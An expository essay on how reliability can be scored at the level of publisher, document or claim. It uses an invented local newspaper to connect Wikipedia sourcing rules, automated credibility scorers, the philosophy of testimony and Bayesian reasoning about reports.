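# Scoring the reliability of publishers, documents and claims

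## What a reliability score can describe

A reliability score is a grade or number for how much people should trust a text. Encyclopedia editors, fact-checkers, search companies and developers of language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) all use such scores, but they score different things. Some score the publisher, meaning the organisation or website that issues a text. Software usually identifies the publisher by its web domain. Some score the document, which is a single article, paper or web page. Others score the claim, a single assertion that can be true or false, such as a date, a quantity or a cause.

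Take an invented example. The *Alder Valley Courier*, a small newspaper with a website, runs this report:

> The town council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane pumping station. Water from the station caused last summer's outbreak of stomach illness, which put 31 people in hospital.

The *Courier* is the publisher, the report is the document, and the report makes several claims. The vote count is routine, since a reporter was in the room and anyone can look up the minutes. The cause of the outbreak is contested, because the company that runs the station blames a street fair. A score for the *Courier* applies to both claims and to everything else the paper prints. A score for the report covers only that report, but still gives the vote count and the cause of the outbreak the same rating. A reader who wants to believe the vote count and doubt the stated cause needs a score for each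 claim.

The word "source" is ambiguous. In Wikipedia's verifiability policy, which governs what the encyclopedia's volunteer editors may cite, it has four meanings: the work, its creator, the publication it appeared in, and the publisher. According to the policy, any of these can affect reliability. A newspaper and the company behind it usually share a web domain, so most scoring can treat the publication and publisher as one. The work, its creator and its publisher can still differ in reliability, as when a careful author writes for a sloppy website or a good newspaper prints a bad article.

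Wikipedia's editors also judge a source's reliability relative to the statement it has to support. Their policy requires several high-quality sources for any exceptional claim, and one of its examples is that a newspaper is not a reliable source for medical claims. Editors record their verdicts on frequently discussed publishers in *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. Under its guidance, weaker sources are enough for mundane claims, but biomedical claims and claims about living people need the strongest sources. By these rules, the *Courier* is reliable enough to support the sentence about the vote but not the one about the outbreak.

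### A rate, a probability and a process

Even after a designer has picked a unit, the number can mean different things. In the strict sense, reliability is the rate at which a source's claims of a stated kind are true. The kind matters because the same source can have very different rates for different kinds of claim. Suppose fact-checkers examine 200 claims from the *Courier* and find 190 of them true, a rate of 95 per cent. Of the 180 routine claims about votes, dates and results, 179 are true, a rate above 99 per cent. Of the 20 claims about disputed causes, 11 are true, a rate of 55 per cent. The 95 per cent average is correct, but it is a poor guide to either sentence in the report.

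A claim-level score estimates the probability that a single claim is true, given the available evidence. A single claim has no rate, because the pumping station either caused the outbreak or did not. The score can change a lot while the publisher's record hardly changes. If a laboratory finds the same strain of bacterium in the station's tank and in the patients, the claim becomes far more probable, but the *Courier*'s record only goes from 190 true claims in 200 to 191 in 201, which is still 95 per cent. During the Second World War, British naval intelligence developed a code that grades the source and the information separately, the first with a letter and the second with a number. NATO still uses it, and "A5" marks an improbable report from a completely reliable source.

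A score may also describe the quality of the process behind a text, such as whether the reporter read the minutes, whether a second person checked the figures, and whether the paper prints corrections. Wikipedia's policy equates more scrutiny of facts and arguments with more reliability. Similarly, Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the mental processes that caused it. A number of epistemologists came to see his paper as a turning point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*. Scoring the process is practical because people can often observe it before anyone knows whether the resulting claim is true.

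But a process that runs once produces only one claim, true or false, which isn't enough to compute a rate. To call the process reliable, we have to say what type of process it was. Suppose the sentence about the outbreak is a causal claim resting on one resident's word. We could class it that way, or as a claim from the *Courier*, or as a claim from a health story in a local newspaper. Each description picks out a different set of past claims, and the share that were true may differ greatly between sets. The article doesn't determine which set to use. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Designers of scoring systems face it whenever they decide whether to give a publisher one score, one per topic, or one per author.

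Published ratings also differ from rates because a rating usually records somebody's judgement, and judges disagree. The encyclopedia article *Perennial sources list* describes how Wikipedia's language editions judge sources differently. Editors of the Persian edition rely heavily on Iranian state media. In 2022 the East StratCom Task Force, a European Union team that tracks Russian disinformation, reported that several other editions were citing pro-Russian sites that the English edition had blacklisted.

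Even a well-made score of any of these kinds cannot guarantee that the next claim is true or false. A publisher that is right 95 per cent of the time issues 50 false claims in every 1,000. A gossip site that is right 40 per cent of the time issues 400 true ones, which may well include the council's vote count, copied from the minutes. The best-known case of false reporting at a respected newspaper is probably that of Jayson Blair, who fabricated stories as a reporter for *The New York Times* until 2003. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya et al., 2024) describes a linguistic comparison by Grieve and Woodfield, who found Blair's false stories less dense in information and less confident in style than his genuine ones. A score for each article might have separated the false stories from the genuine ones, which a score for the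 newspaper could not have done, but one reporter's articles are weak evidence that a general detector would work.

### Competence, honesty and selection

A reporter is competent on a subject if what she believes about it is usually true, and honest if she reports what she believes. Incompetence and dishonesty both produce false claims, but in different circumstances. A reporter who cannot read a budget gets budgets wrong whoever benefits, while a dishonest reporter gets the figures right until somebody has a reason to change them. If the *Courier*'s owner wanted to buy the Mill Lane site cheaply, the paper's 179 correct routine claims would be no reason to trust its sentence on the outbreak, because nobody there had a motive to falsify routine claims such as vote counts.

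Selection, the choice of what to report, is harder to fit into a score. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, compare the opening paragraphs of three reports on a 2003 battle between American troops and Iraqi fighters in the city of Samarra. Only Fox News mentioned that the Americans had captured eight Iraqis, only *The New York Times* mentioned the anger of local people, and only Al Jazeera mentioned that the corpses in the city's hospital were those of civilians. Fox reported that "at least 54" Iraqis were killed, while the *Times* reported "as many as 54". All these statements could be true, yet each report would give its readers a quite different picture of the battle.

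The three economists define distortion and filtering in terms of a news outlet's reporting strategy, the rule that turns the set of facts it gathers, *s*, into the report it issues, *n*. Under distortion, the report is a statement about *s* that may not match it. Under filtering, the report doesn't have room for all the facts, so the outlet has to leave some out. They count needlessly hiding a known fact as distortion, so some of what people loosely call omission is dishonesty and some is selection.

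A truthful strategy is always at least as informative as a distorted one, whatever the reader wants to do with the news. Sometimes the two are equally informative. If a newspaper added exactly 1,000 to every crowd figure, it would never print a true one, but a reader who knew the habit could recover them all. Ways of filtering facts usually can't be ranked, because a newspaper that picks the facts most favourable to one party is best for some decisions, and one that picks the opposite facts is best for others. A scale from less to more accurate therefore makes sense, but a scale from worse to better selection must also specify whom the selection is for.

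Selection is also hard to observe. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026), a paper on automated analysis of media bias, treats it as editorial gatekeeping over which events count as news or which details go in, and lists it separately from a domain's long-term reputation. *Towards Corpus-Scale Discovery of Selection Biases in News Coverage* (2023) points out that to measure selection from published text alone, an analyst would have to know every story the publisher could have run. The paper compares what two outlets wrote about the same topic at about the same time. A difference shows that the outlets' interests diverge, but not which of them, if either, left out something important. If the *Courier* had failed to mention that a dozen of the 31 patients never drank water from Mill Lane, only someone with the hospital's figures would have noticed.

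### What an automated scorer takes in and puts out

Software that scores reliability usually works in two steps, which Srba and colleagues describe in their survey of 175 papers. One program first detects signals, which are small pieces of evidence such as biased wording, a logical fallacy, a claim that fact-checkers have rejected, or the reputation of the domain. A second program then combines the signals into a label, such as "low" or "high", or into a number. There is no standard scale, so a score of 0.7 can mean different things in different systems, and it may not be a probability that anything is true.

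Some scorers look only at where a text comes from. *JADE* (2026), a method for grading answers to open-ended professional questions, includes a module that takes the web addresses an answer cites and sorts their domains into four tiers, each with a fixed score. It then computes a weighted average,

$$Q = \frac{\sum_i S_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{i},$$

where *S*ᵢ is the tier score of the *i*-th address, so that the first counts fully, the second half and the third a third. With made-up tier scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in that order, *Q* comes to 0.71. List the same three addresses in reverse and it drops to 0.49. What the cited pages contain does not enter the formula.

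Other scorers judge a publisher from descriptions of it, without reading its articles. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), a language model reads background on a news outlet, including a Wikipedia summary, and rates the outlet's reliability as "low", "medium" or "high". It scored about 70 per cent on an existing set of labelled outlets, so it gave many of them the wrong grade.

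Search systems use many of these scores. In retrieval, a program picks the passages from a large collection that are most likely to help with a query. A common method converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, then fetches the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the program then gives those passages to a language model along with the user's question, and the model uses them to write its answer. Designers often add reranking, a second scoring that reorders the passages before they reach a person or a model.

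A false report about Mill Lane matches a question about Mill Lane in meaning just as well as a true one, which is why designers add reliability scores. *RAVE* (Li and Zubiaga, 2025) describes a system that judges whether evidence could settle a claim. The system ranks each fetched snippet by 0.6 times its relevance plus 0.4 times its domain's credibility score, which lies between 0.4 and 1.0. A *Courier* snippet with a relevance of 0.8 and a credibility of 0.5 would score 0.68. A general passage on waterborne illness from a famous broadcaster, with a relevance of 0.6 and a credibility of 1.0, would score 0.76 and rank higher. The system also gives the credibility scores to the language model in its instructions, so they can affect both which snippets the model receives and how it treats them. Li and Zubiaga state explicitly that the credibility score estimates a source's general reliability,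 not the truth of individual claims.

### Why designers choose different units

People may ultimately want to know whether a claim is reliable, but many systems score domains instead, largely because of coverage. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) looked up each domain in its dataset on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates publishers, and obtained ratings for 92.2 per cent of the articles. No archive of checked claims covers nearly as large a share. Domain ratings would probably cover less of the open web, since research datasets tend to draw on publishers that somebody has already noticed. A missing rating is also ambiguous. According to the notes to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, editors may never have discussed a publisher because it is obviously excellent, is obviously poor, or covers a niche.

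Scoring publishers also costs less than scoring claims, because one rating covers every page on a publisher's site, while each new claim needs its own search for evidence and its own judgement. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested cheaper language models on about 12,000 political claims, but tested the more expensive ones, which reason at length or search the web, on only 6,000. To judge the reliability of news sources, the paper used existing domain scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100.

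New publishers, however, have no reputation to look up. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which larger language models tended to refuse to rate little-known sites for lack of information. The paper's own system is not given the domain's name. It rates a site's articles for factual accuracy, bias, propaganda and misleading headlines, then adds up the ratings, giving more weight to recent years. An article from the site's latest year counts fully, one from the year before counts half, and one from two years before counts a third. Using the accuracy ratings alone, the system matched Media Bias/Fact Check's five-level factuality grades for 95 per cent of domains, against 90 per cent without the weighting by date. An older method that relied on language models' existing knowledge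 of publishers matched 85 per cent, and most of its errors were on the 30 newest sites.

Those percentages measure agreement with human raters, who can be wrong themselves. Grading the 300 publishers also took roughly 100,000 readings, because four language-model modules read each of 25,141 articles. That is about 84 articles per publisher, and a site in its first week may have five. For a site like that, a designer can do little except check its claims against other available evidence.

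## Trusting a speaker and trusting a statement

People reading a website in its first week, like people getting directions from a stranger, have to decide whether to believe a source whose record they don't know. Philosophers study this decision under the term "testimony", which covers any serious statement meant to inform someone, in court or out of it. They disagree about when a hearer is justified in believing testimony, and about whether she is then trusting the speaker or the words.

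Reductionists think a listener needs positive reasons to consider a speaker reliable, and that those reasons must ultimately rest on something other than testimony, such as her own observation and memory. Anti-reductionists think she may believe what people tell her unless she has a reason to doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces the first view to David Hume and the second to Thomas Reid, and introduces the dispute with a sports result. You are clearly justified in believing that your team won if you hear it from a friend who is a highly reliable sports reporter, but it is much less clear that you are if you hear it from a stranger you know nothing about.

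The most ambitious reductionists ask for evidence that people in general tell the truth. C. A. J. Coady objected in 1992 that nobody could collect it. To check Alice's word I may need Bill's, and to check Bill's I may need Carly's, so the checking either comes back to Alice or never ends. Hardly anyone has personally confirmed enough history or medicine to know that testimony on those subjects is usually right. Coady also argued that testimony could not be wholly unreliable, because if a community's reports never matched the facts, a visitor could not work out what its words meant. At most this shows that a good share of what people say is true. It doesn't help us judge a new website, because someone who learned the language from mostly honest speakers can still use it to write false stories.

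Reductionists reply that trusting by default permits gullibility. The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines that aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English. It reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. A passer-by who picks it up has no evidence that the report is false, but it would be odd to believe it.

For a scoring system, the dispute is about how to treat a publisher that nobody has rated. A reductionist would give it no credit until there was some evidence of its reliability, which would disadvantage an honest new village newspaper. An anti-reductionist would start from trust and deduct for warning signs, so a publisher could escape a bad reputation by registering a new domain. Either default is a policy rather than a measurement, so a system should display it differently from a score based on a publisher's record.

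### One assertion on one occasion

Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994) defends a more modest reductionism. Fricker agrees with Coady that nobody could confirm from scratch that testimony in general is reliable, because children acquire their language and much of their picture of the world by simply trusting adults. But a hearer needs only evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this assertion on this occasion, and Fricker thinks hearers can often get it.

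In Fricker's definition, a speaker is trustworthy with respect to an utterance if the utterance is sincere and the speaker is competent on the point, meaning that if she were sincerely to assert it on that occasion, it would be true. The definition says "would" because Fricker wants trustworthiness to be a fact about the speaker, so that a hearer can separate what she already knew about the subject from what the speaker's word adds. If the test were only that the speaker hadn't in fact said something false, a reader who already knew from the council's minutes that the count was 7 to 4 would have to call the *Courier* trustworthy on the vote, even though she had learned nothing about the newspaper.

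By this definition, a notoriously inaccurate man can be trustworthy about what he had for breakfast, and a careful woman can be untrustworthy about a matter in which she is emotionally involved. Fricker allows hearers to assume a speaker is competent on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as where they work or which familiar objects are in front of them, as long as the hearers stay alert for signs of trouble. On subjects where people often go wrong, a hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. The *Courier*'s vote count is close to an everyday observation because the reporter was in the room. The cause of an outbreak isn't something a reporter can simply observe, so Fricker would want to know whom the reporter asked.

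Fricker accepts a speaker's track record as evidence, but thinks an explanation of why the speaker made the statement is better evidence and should take precedence when the two conflict. If the *Courier*'s owner wanted the Mill Lane site, that would explain why the paper printed its sentence about the outbreak.

Fricker also expects hearers to pick up insincerity from a speaker's tone and manner, mostly without thinking about it. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues from psychological research on lie detection that people who monitor speakers this way do no better than people who trust blindly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites empirical work on the other side. The dispute matters little for print, where tone of voice and manner are mostly missing. Software could borrow Fricker's test of competence by scoring a publisher separately for each kind of claim and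 then adjusting for the circumstances of the individual report. She expected any useful generalisations about reliability to concern particular subjects or types of speaker, not testimony as a whole.

Fricker would probably not describe such software as learning from testimony. She sets aside what she calls a "barometer" approach, in which an observer correlates the sounds some creatures make with the state of the world without treating the sounds as speech. A program that has learned which domains and writing styles tend to go with false stories uses text this way. It may predict well, but it does not model why this speaker made this claim, so it is likely to miss the owner's interest in Mill Lane.

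### Taking someone's word

In a 1979 essay, G. E. M. Anscombe distinguished believing a person from believing what the person says. Suppose a man tries to deceive you about when a train leaves, but he has misread the timetable, so the time he tells you is correct. If you knew both his intention and his mistake, you would believe what he said because he said it, without believing him.

Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, built a theory of testimony, known as the assurance view, around believing the speaker. A speaker who openly tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and Moran argues that this gives you a different kind of reason for belief from ordinary evidence. Petroff's *Understanding that We're Getting Told* recounts Moran's main illustration, from the film *Blow-Up*. A photographer finds what appears to be a corpse in one of his pictures of a park. The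 photograph is evidence whatever he believed or intended when he took it. Had he sketched the scene instead, the sketch would give his friends a reason to believe in the corpse only because he vouched for what it showed.

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling as an invitation to trust. If a woman tells a man that it is noon and he doesn't think her word gives him any reason to believe it, he slights her, unless he doubts only her watch because he saw her bang it against a lamp-post. Someone who overheard the remark could ignore it without slighting anyone. The woman also takes on an obligation, because a man who accepts her word may demand her reasons and accuse her of misleading him if she has none.

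Lackey's objection is about eavesdroppers. Suppose your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. You and Evelyn know the same things about your friend and are equally good judges of what people say. Only you received an assurance, yet it is hard to see how your belief is any better founded than hers. Graham (2020), in *Critical Review of Richard Moran's The Exchange of Words*, replies that Moran, unlike Hinchman, can accept this. Only the person addressed has a right to complain if the claim is false, but anyone who knows that the speaker has exposed herself to complaint has the same reason to believe her. Similarly, every driver can expect most others to keep roughly to the speed limit, even though only the police can enforce it.

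This answer makes assurance look a lot like evidence, and Graham calls it a distinctive kind of evidence. Moran objects that a cigarette butt loses its value as evidence once a detective learns that somebody left it on purpose, whereas speech is always on purpose and keeps its value. Graham answers that we distrust the butt because we imagine someone planting it to mislead, and that evidence left for our benefit can be good. I find no reason to treat a publisher's assurances differently.

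A site publishes a staff page or a corrections column to show that it is reliable, and the strength of that evidence depends on whether the site faces any consequences for being wrong.

It is less obvious that a reader can trust a publisher as she trusts a person, rather than just rely on it as she relies on a clock. Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, holds that trust has theoretical importance only in the assurance view, so for a reductionist the question hardly arises. Hinchman includes a journal's readers among the people a writer may be telling something, so being in print does not by itself rule out this kind of trust. A newspaper that names its editor, prints corrections and answers for libel has accepted something like a speaker's responsibility, and readers it misleads can feel wronged. But the editor who answers for the sentence on the outbreak may never have considered whether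 it is true, and perhaps nobody gave readers their considered word that it was.

A publisher's responsibility also covers only part of what appears on its domain, and doesn't normally extend to readers' comments. If the *Courier* writes that the company blames a street fair, the paper vouches that the company said so, not that the fair was to blame. To account for assurance, a scorer would have to identify the claims a publisher makes in its own voice, which no domain score can do.

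### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

In *Learning from Words* (2008), Lackey argues that hearers learn from what speakers say, whatever the speakers believe. Philosophy Now's review of the book contrasts this "statement view" with the dominant "belief view", on which words are only a means of passing on the speaker's beliefs. Her best-known case is Stella, a creationist who teaches fourth-grade biology. Stella has read the textbooks on evolution, but her religious commitments prevent her from believing them. She still tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her.

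Lackey concludes that the pupils now know this. If so, they learned it from someone who didn't know it herself, since Stella doesn't believe it and knowledge requires belief. That contradicts the view that testimony can only transmit knowledge from a speaker who already has it. It is also a problem for Fricker's definition, because Stella is not sincere and so is not trustworthy about her own lesson. Fricker had considered a simpler condition, that if the speaker were to assert the claim on that occasion, it would be true. Stella may well meet that condition. Fricker moved to sincerity and competence because a hearer can assess those. She treated the liar who happens to speak the truth as a fluke, but Stella is accurate because she sticks to the textbook.

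In a second case, a speaker makes a true statement that she isn't justified in believing. An eye doctor wrongly tells Persia that her drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and tells Fred about it. Her belief was unjustified because she had good reason to distrust her eyes. Fred doesn't know about the doctor's warning, and Lackey thinks he learns from Persia that there was a badger.

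Defenders of transmission have replied that Stella learned about evolution from someone who does know about it, and that this knowledge passes through her to the class. The reply works for Stella but not for every such case. Suppose a *Courier* reporter tests the Mill Lane tank with a good kit and gets a positive result. She thinks such kits are rubbish, but the paper's rules require her to print that the tank is contaminated, which is true. Readers who have good reason to trust the paper's testing seem to learn something that nobody knew before.

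The assurance view fits Stella's case better than one might expect. Graham explains that Moran recognises a kind of sincerity that means having the justification one claims to have, whether or not one holds the belief. Stella could answer a pupil's challenge by opening the textbook. Her case therefore counts much more against theories that base trust on the speaker's belief than against those that base it on her ability to back up her words.

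Many people in publishing are in Stella's position. Translators and subeditors pass on claims about which they may have no opinion, and it is unclear whether a language model believes anything. On the statement view, a scorer can ignore what the source believes and assess how reliably the text states the truth. The scorer can still judge claims as a class rather than one at a time. Stella is reliable about what she takes from the textbook, but her pupils would be unwise to extend that trust to her remarks about nutrition. Lackey's theory also requires the hearer to have enough reason for her trust that it is not irrational. By that standard, users who had no reason to rely on a scoring system would not be justified in trusting even an accurate score, as with the aliens' notebook.

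### Rival experts and the charge of fallacy

Readers often have to choose between two speakers who both claim to know. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the arguments the speakers give for their own views and against each other's, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the speakers (including credentials), the speakers' interests and biases, and their track records. Only the arguments bear directly on the claim, while credentials, interests and track records concern the expert. Agreement is evidence about the expert, and also supports the claim if the other experts reached their views independently. For example, a guru's disciples will agree with him whatever he says, so their agreement adds no evidence.

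A reader who can't follow the bacteriology may still notice that the hospital's specialist answers every objection while the company's changes the subject. Goldman allows her to treat that as an indirect sign of who knows more, though it is a weak one because a practised debater can give the same impression. Track records are more useful when outsiders can check them, as when an astronomer predicts an eclipse and anyone can see whether it happens. The causes of outbreaks are harder to check, and critics of Goldman's approach object that applying such tests properly takes the expertise that the layperson lacks.

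Using much of this evidence, or any publisher score, might seem to commit both the ad hominem fallacy, which attacks the person instead of what she said, and the genetic fallacy, which judges a claim by its origin. That charge is fair when the speaker has offered an argument that her audience can check for themselves. Suppose an engineer employed by the company argues that the station can't have caused a dozen patients' illness because they never drank water from Mill Lane. Her salary has no bearing on whether the conclusion follows. But it is relevant if readers have to take her word that the patients never drank the water.

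In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) defend using source information on Bayesian grounds, treating an argument as evidence that should raise or lower the probability of a claim. In their example, people should treat a doctor's advice on medical treatment differently from an anonymous blogger's. In their two experiments, content and source combined multiplicatively in people's judgements, as the Bayesian model predicts. Roughly, a good argument gained more from a reliable source than a poor argument did.

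It is still a mistake to treat an untrustworthy source as disproof. On the same Bayesian account, a report counts against a claim only if the source is more likely to make it when the claim is false than when it is true. A habitual liar might be such a source, but a gossip site that prints whatever it hears is not. If the site reports that the council voted 7 to 4, its readers have about as much reason to believe that count as they had before. A scorer that marks the count false because of the site's domain commits the genetic fallacy.

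## What a source's record says about one claim

The likelihood ratio measures how much a report should change readers' belief in a claim. It is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the gossip site's vote count, it is close to 1. To work out how probable the claim is, a reader also needs the base rate, which is how often claims of that kind are true, regardless of whether anyone has reported them. Bayes' rule, the standard theorem for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two.

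The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 75 per cent is 3 to 1. Write $C$ for the claim and $R$ for the report. The probability of both together is $P(C)\,P(R\mid C)$, and it is also $P(R)\,P(C\mid R)$, so $P(C\mid R)=P(C)\,P(R\mid C)/P(R)$. The same equation holds with "not $C$" in place of $C$. Dividing one by the other cancels $P(R)$ and leaves

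$$\frac{P(C\mid R)}{P(\neg C\mid R)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}\times\frac{P(R\mid C)}{P(R\mid \neg C)}$$

The odds after the report are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the *Courier* reports on the valley's wells and is right nine times in ten, whether a well is contaminated or clean. When it calls a well contaminated, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. In a district where half the wells are contaminated, even odds become 9 to 1, a 90 per cent probability that the well is contaminated. In a district where one well in a hundred is contaminated, odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 per cent.

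Of 1,000 wells in the second district, 10 are contaminated, and the *Courier* correctly reports 9 of them. It also wrongly reports contamination in 99 of the 990 clean wells. The paper is therefore right about 900 of the 1,000 wells, but only 9 of its 108 reports of contamination are true.

Fact-checkers usually keep a different record, the share of a paper's printed claims that were true. That share already includes a base rate. A record of the *Courier*'s alarms in the second district would show 9 true out of 108, and a reader who lowered that figure because contamination is rare would be counting the rarity twice. The rate can mislead when it is applied to claims with a different base rate. The *Courier* was right about 11 of 20 disputed causes. If the pumping station is about as likely a cause as those in the earlier cases were, 55 per cent is a fair estimate for Mill Lane. But suppose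 pumping stations cause only one such outbreak in ten. If the causes in the record started at roughly even odds, the *Courier*'s claim has a likelihood ratio of 11 to 9, or about 1.2, which raises the probability from 10 per cent to about 12.

### Miracles and lottery tickets

David Hume argued in "Of Miracles" (1748) that testimony loses force in proportion to how unusual the reported event is. He quoted a Roman saying about a story too incredible to believe even from Cato, a statesman famous for his integrity. His maxim was that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be even more miraculous. A story is more likely true than false only if the likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against the event. If those odds are a million to one, the witness must be more than a million times likelier to tell the story if the event happened than if it did not.

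The Scottish minister George Campbell complained in 1762 that if "miraculous" just means "improbable", Hume's maxim is certainly true and hardly worth stating. Earman reprints Campbell's reply and several others in *Hume's Abject Failure*, and agrees that Hume's argument mostly fails. Millican (2013) calls Earman's attack "abusive and merciless" in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, but the mathematics doesn't depend on which of them is right.

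Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, objected that people rightly believe very improbable reports every day. His best example was a lottery. Suppose a newspaper that prints the right winning number 90 per cent of the time reports that ticket 427,318 has won, out of a million tickets. The odds against that ticket were 999,999 to 1, and a likelihood ratio of 9 would only reduce them to 111,111 to 1. Yet readers rightly have little doubt about the result.

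The likelihood ratio here is not 9. If ticket 427,318 won, the newspaper prints that number with probability 0.9. If another ticket won, the newspaper makes a mistake with probability 0.1, and the mistake could be any of 999,999 wrong numbers. Assuming it favours none of them, the chance that it prints 427,318 is about one in ten million. So the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1/999{,}999}=8{,}999{,}991$$

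and multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 999,999 gives exactly 9 to 1. The announcement is 90 per cent credible, the same as the newspaper's general accuracy.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace compared this case with one in which the report is probably false. A witness who is right nine times in ten sees a ball drawn from an urn of 999 black balls and one white, and says it was white. The probability that it was white is 9 in 1,008, less than 1 per cent. The white ball was as likely to be drawn as any given number out of a thousand. But this witness has only two possible answers, so every time she misreports a black ball she says "white", whereas the newspaper's errors are spread over a million tickets.

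The district where half the wells are contaminated is like a lottery with two tickets, because a well is equally likely to be contaminated or clean. When all the possible answers are equally likely beforehand and the source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the probability that a report is true equals the source's accuracy, however many answers there are. The probability is lower when the reported answer is much rarer than the answers the source could confuse with it.

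Price missed this when he argued that honest testimony that is wrong one time in ten makes an event 90 per cent probable whatever the odds against it. He gave the example of someone who reports drawing the single black ball from a heap with 99 white ones. As in the well problem, the probability that the report is true is 8 per cent. He had a better case with a newspaper that specialises in uncommon facts, such as a person reaching a hundred or a woman giving birth to triplets, and gets two in three of them right. Under Hume's rule, readers would reject all such stories, but by assumption two-thirds are true. The newspaper's record comes from improbable stories, so it needs no further discount for improbability.

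The lottery result can fail when a witness has a motive to name a particular number. In Laplace's version with a thousand numbers, an accurate witness's report that number 79 came up is 90 per cent credible. If she has money on 79, and would name it in one of every nine lies, the figure drops to 7.5 per cent. Price made a similar point with two equally improbable announcements. People would readily believe that number 1500 was the first drawn in a lottery, but would hesitate over number 1, because somebody might have made that up to cause a stir.

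Earman thinks religious miracles could resemble either the lottery or the urn, depending on what else the witness might have seen. He also separates two readings of the saying about Cato. For any witness who sometimes errs or lies, some story is too improbable to believe on that witness's word. It doesn't follow that there is a story no possible witness could make credible, unless its probability was zero to begin with.

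In the *Courier*'s report, the vote count is more like the lottery, because eleven councillors can split in many ways and a careless reporter has no special reason to arrive at 7 to 4. The cause of the outbreak is more like the urn, because there are two main possible causes, and an owner who wanted the site would have a reason to prefer one of them. So the two sentences would deserve different amounts of trust even if the paper were equally accurate on both subjects.

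### What an average hides

A newspaper is usually more accurate on some subjects than on others. Suppose a county newspaper prints 900 routine claims and 100 contested ones in a month, and 98 per cent of the routine claims are true but only 68 per cent of the contested ones. Then 882 plus 68, or 950, of its 1,000 claims are true, and it scores 95 per cent. That score implies odds of 19 to 1 that a claim is true, but the odds for a contested claim are only about 2 to 1. Anyone who applies the score to a contested claim overstates the odds roughly ninefold, and people are most likely to look up a score when a claim is contested.

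The average also depends on what the newspaper prints. If it adds 9,000 sports results, also 98 per cent accurate, its score rises to 97.7 per cent with no improvement in its reporting. A rival could be more accurate on both kinds of claim, with 99 per cent of routine claims and 75 per cent of contested ones right. But if half of its claims are contested, it scores 87 per cent, eight points below the first newspaper's original score.

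An average can also become outdated. The OSINTion's *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source*, a newsletter for investigators who work from public material, warns that a source's reliability can change when its leadership or editorial direction does. Researchers have measured how much accuracy varies within publishers, but a designer who accepts this variation still has to decide how to divide a publisher's record.

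### Which record to use

The record for claims like the one about Mill Lane depends on which claims are counted as like it. Suppose that 95 per cent of the *Courier*'s claims are true, 85 per cent of its health desk's, 60 per cent of this author's, and 55 per cent of the paper's claims about disputed causes. All four figures are correct, and the Mill Lane claim belongs to all four groups.

This is the generality problem, which first arose for process reliabilism, Goldman's theory of justified belief. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) imagine that Smith sees a maple tree through a window. The process in her eyes and brain belongs to endless types, including seeing something, identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction. People are generally very bad at the last of these, but Smith can see the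 tree clearly because the obstruction is a pane of glass.

Conee and Feldman think a solution has to select the relevant type by a general principle, and its results have to fit our considered judgements about which beliefs are justified. The type also can't already include a verdict on the evidence, as "belief based on adequate evidence" does. Without a general principle, they say, reliabilism is like the theory that a suitable type of horse wins races, where we learn which horses were suitable from the results. A scoring system would have the same fault if its designers blamed the author for some false stories and the newspaper for others, depending on which made the system look better.

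They reject each likely source of a principle. Everyday categories are too coarse, because a quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has. William Alston hoped that each process would belong to one natural kind, as each of us is more basically a human being than an object weighing more than ten pounds. But Smith's process is electrochemical, perceptual and visual, and all three are scientific kinds.

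Mark Heller proposed that context determines the type. That works when Jones has just listed three ways to start his old car and says that the one he used today is reliable. In most conversations nobody has listed the options, and a speaker may be wrong about what happened. Jones might dismiss Smith's identification of a bird because she only glimpsed it in bad light, not knowing that she recognised its song. Conee and Feldman conclude that without a brand new idea the problem "looks insoluble".

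Heller's proposal is more useful to a designer than to a theorist of knowledge, because a designer knows what the score is for. A reader wants a newspaper's overall rate when deciding whether to subscribe, but not when wondering about Mill Lane. Knowing the purpose still doesn't settle whether to judge the sentence by its author or by its topic.

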